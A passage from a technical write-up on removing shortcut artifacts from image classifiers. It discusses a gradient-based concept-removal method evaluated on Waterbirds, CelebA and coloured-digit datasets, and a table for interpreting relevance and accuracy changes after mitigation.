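The tiny validation groups probably explain much of this instability. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single changed prediction moves the average of the four groups by 12.5 points. If a researcher uses these accuracies to choose the layer or the strength of a penalty, the choice depends largely on luck. Pasting the artifact into more validation images would help, where possible.

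### Finding the right direction without fixing the network

A mitigation can also target the right feature and still not help. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, looked for artifacts in trained networks without artifact labels. They split the activations of image patches into a small set of concept directions. For each misclassified image, they then shifted the activations in the gradient direction that reduces the error and recorded which concepts appeared or disappeared.

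The shift would add the water concept when a network misses a waterbird because there is no water in the picture, and remove it when the network mistakes a landbird on a beach for a waterbird. A concept's bias score is the average of two rates: how often the shift adds it when the network has missed the class, and how often the shift removes it when the network has wrongly predicted the class. Vitry and colleagues removed all concepts that scored above 0.55 and left the weights as they were. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random.

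| Dataset (artifact) | Worst group, original | High-scoring concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, blond hair (gender) | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits, biased audit images | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Coloured digits, unbiased audit images | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Coloured digits, differently biased audit images | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

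Vitry and colleagues looked for concepts in held-out images, which they call audit images. Removing the high-scoring concepts helped on the two photograph datasets. On the coloured digits, it did not raise worst-group accuracy, whichever audit images they used, even though the concepts they found there were clearly related to colour. They suggest that the colour direction is entangled with the shape of the digits, so removing colour also damages shape.

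The blond-hair network showed the opposite pattern. The concepts correlated only weakly with gender, the labelled artifact, but removing them raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. Many of them covered hair length, lips or eye make-up, which carry partial information about gender. Someone who checked only whether the concepts matched the gender label would have rejected a useful correction.

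A rise in overall accuracy can be misleading. In the random control on Waterbirds, removing random concepts raised overall accuracy from 82.1% to 84.8%, while accuracy on the worst group fell slightly.

Retraining with group labels can work far better when there are enough labels. Vitry and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% for DFR on Waterbirds, with a larger network. DFR reached 4.8% on the symmetric squares, where Delzer and Bender gave it eight images per group.

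### Reading the measures together

The table assumes that the changes are larger than the differences between control networks fine-tuned with different random seeds.

| Result after the mitigation | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact relevance down, biased accuracy up, clean accuracy steady | The network relies less on the artifact | Check each class and the worst group |
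| Artifact relevance down, biased accuracy unchanged and still far below clean accuracy | The heatmap changed but the decisions did not | Look for other directions that carry the artifact, and check when a conditional correction is active |
| Artifact relevance down, biased accuracy unchanged and close to clean accuracy from the start | The artifact contributed to the score but rarely decided the class | Test images near the decision boundary |
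| Artifact relevance down, both accuracies down | The mitigation damaged useful features | Count the predictions per class, then try a conditional correction or retraining |
| Artifact relevance steady or up, biased accuracy up | The network improved in a way the share does not capture | Check the mask, the signs and the raw relevance |
| Biased accuracy up, clean accuracy down | The mitigation removed valid evidence along with the artifact | Correct only images with the artifact, or fit a cleaner CAV |
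| Sensitivity to the CAV near zero, biased accuracy still low | The CAV covers only part of the artifact's effect | Fit CAVs at other layers and compare them with the change that inserting the artifact causes |
| Average group accuracy up, worst-group accuracy down | The gain came at the expense of a small group | Collect or create more images of that group before choosing a method |
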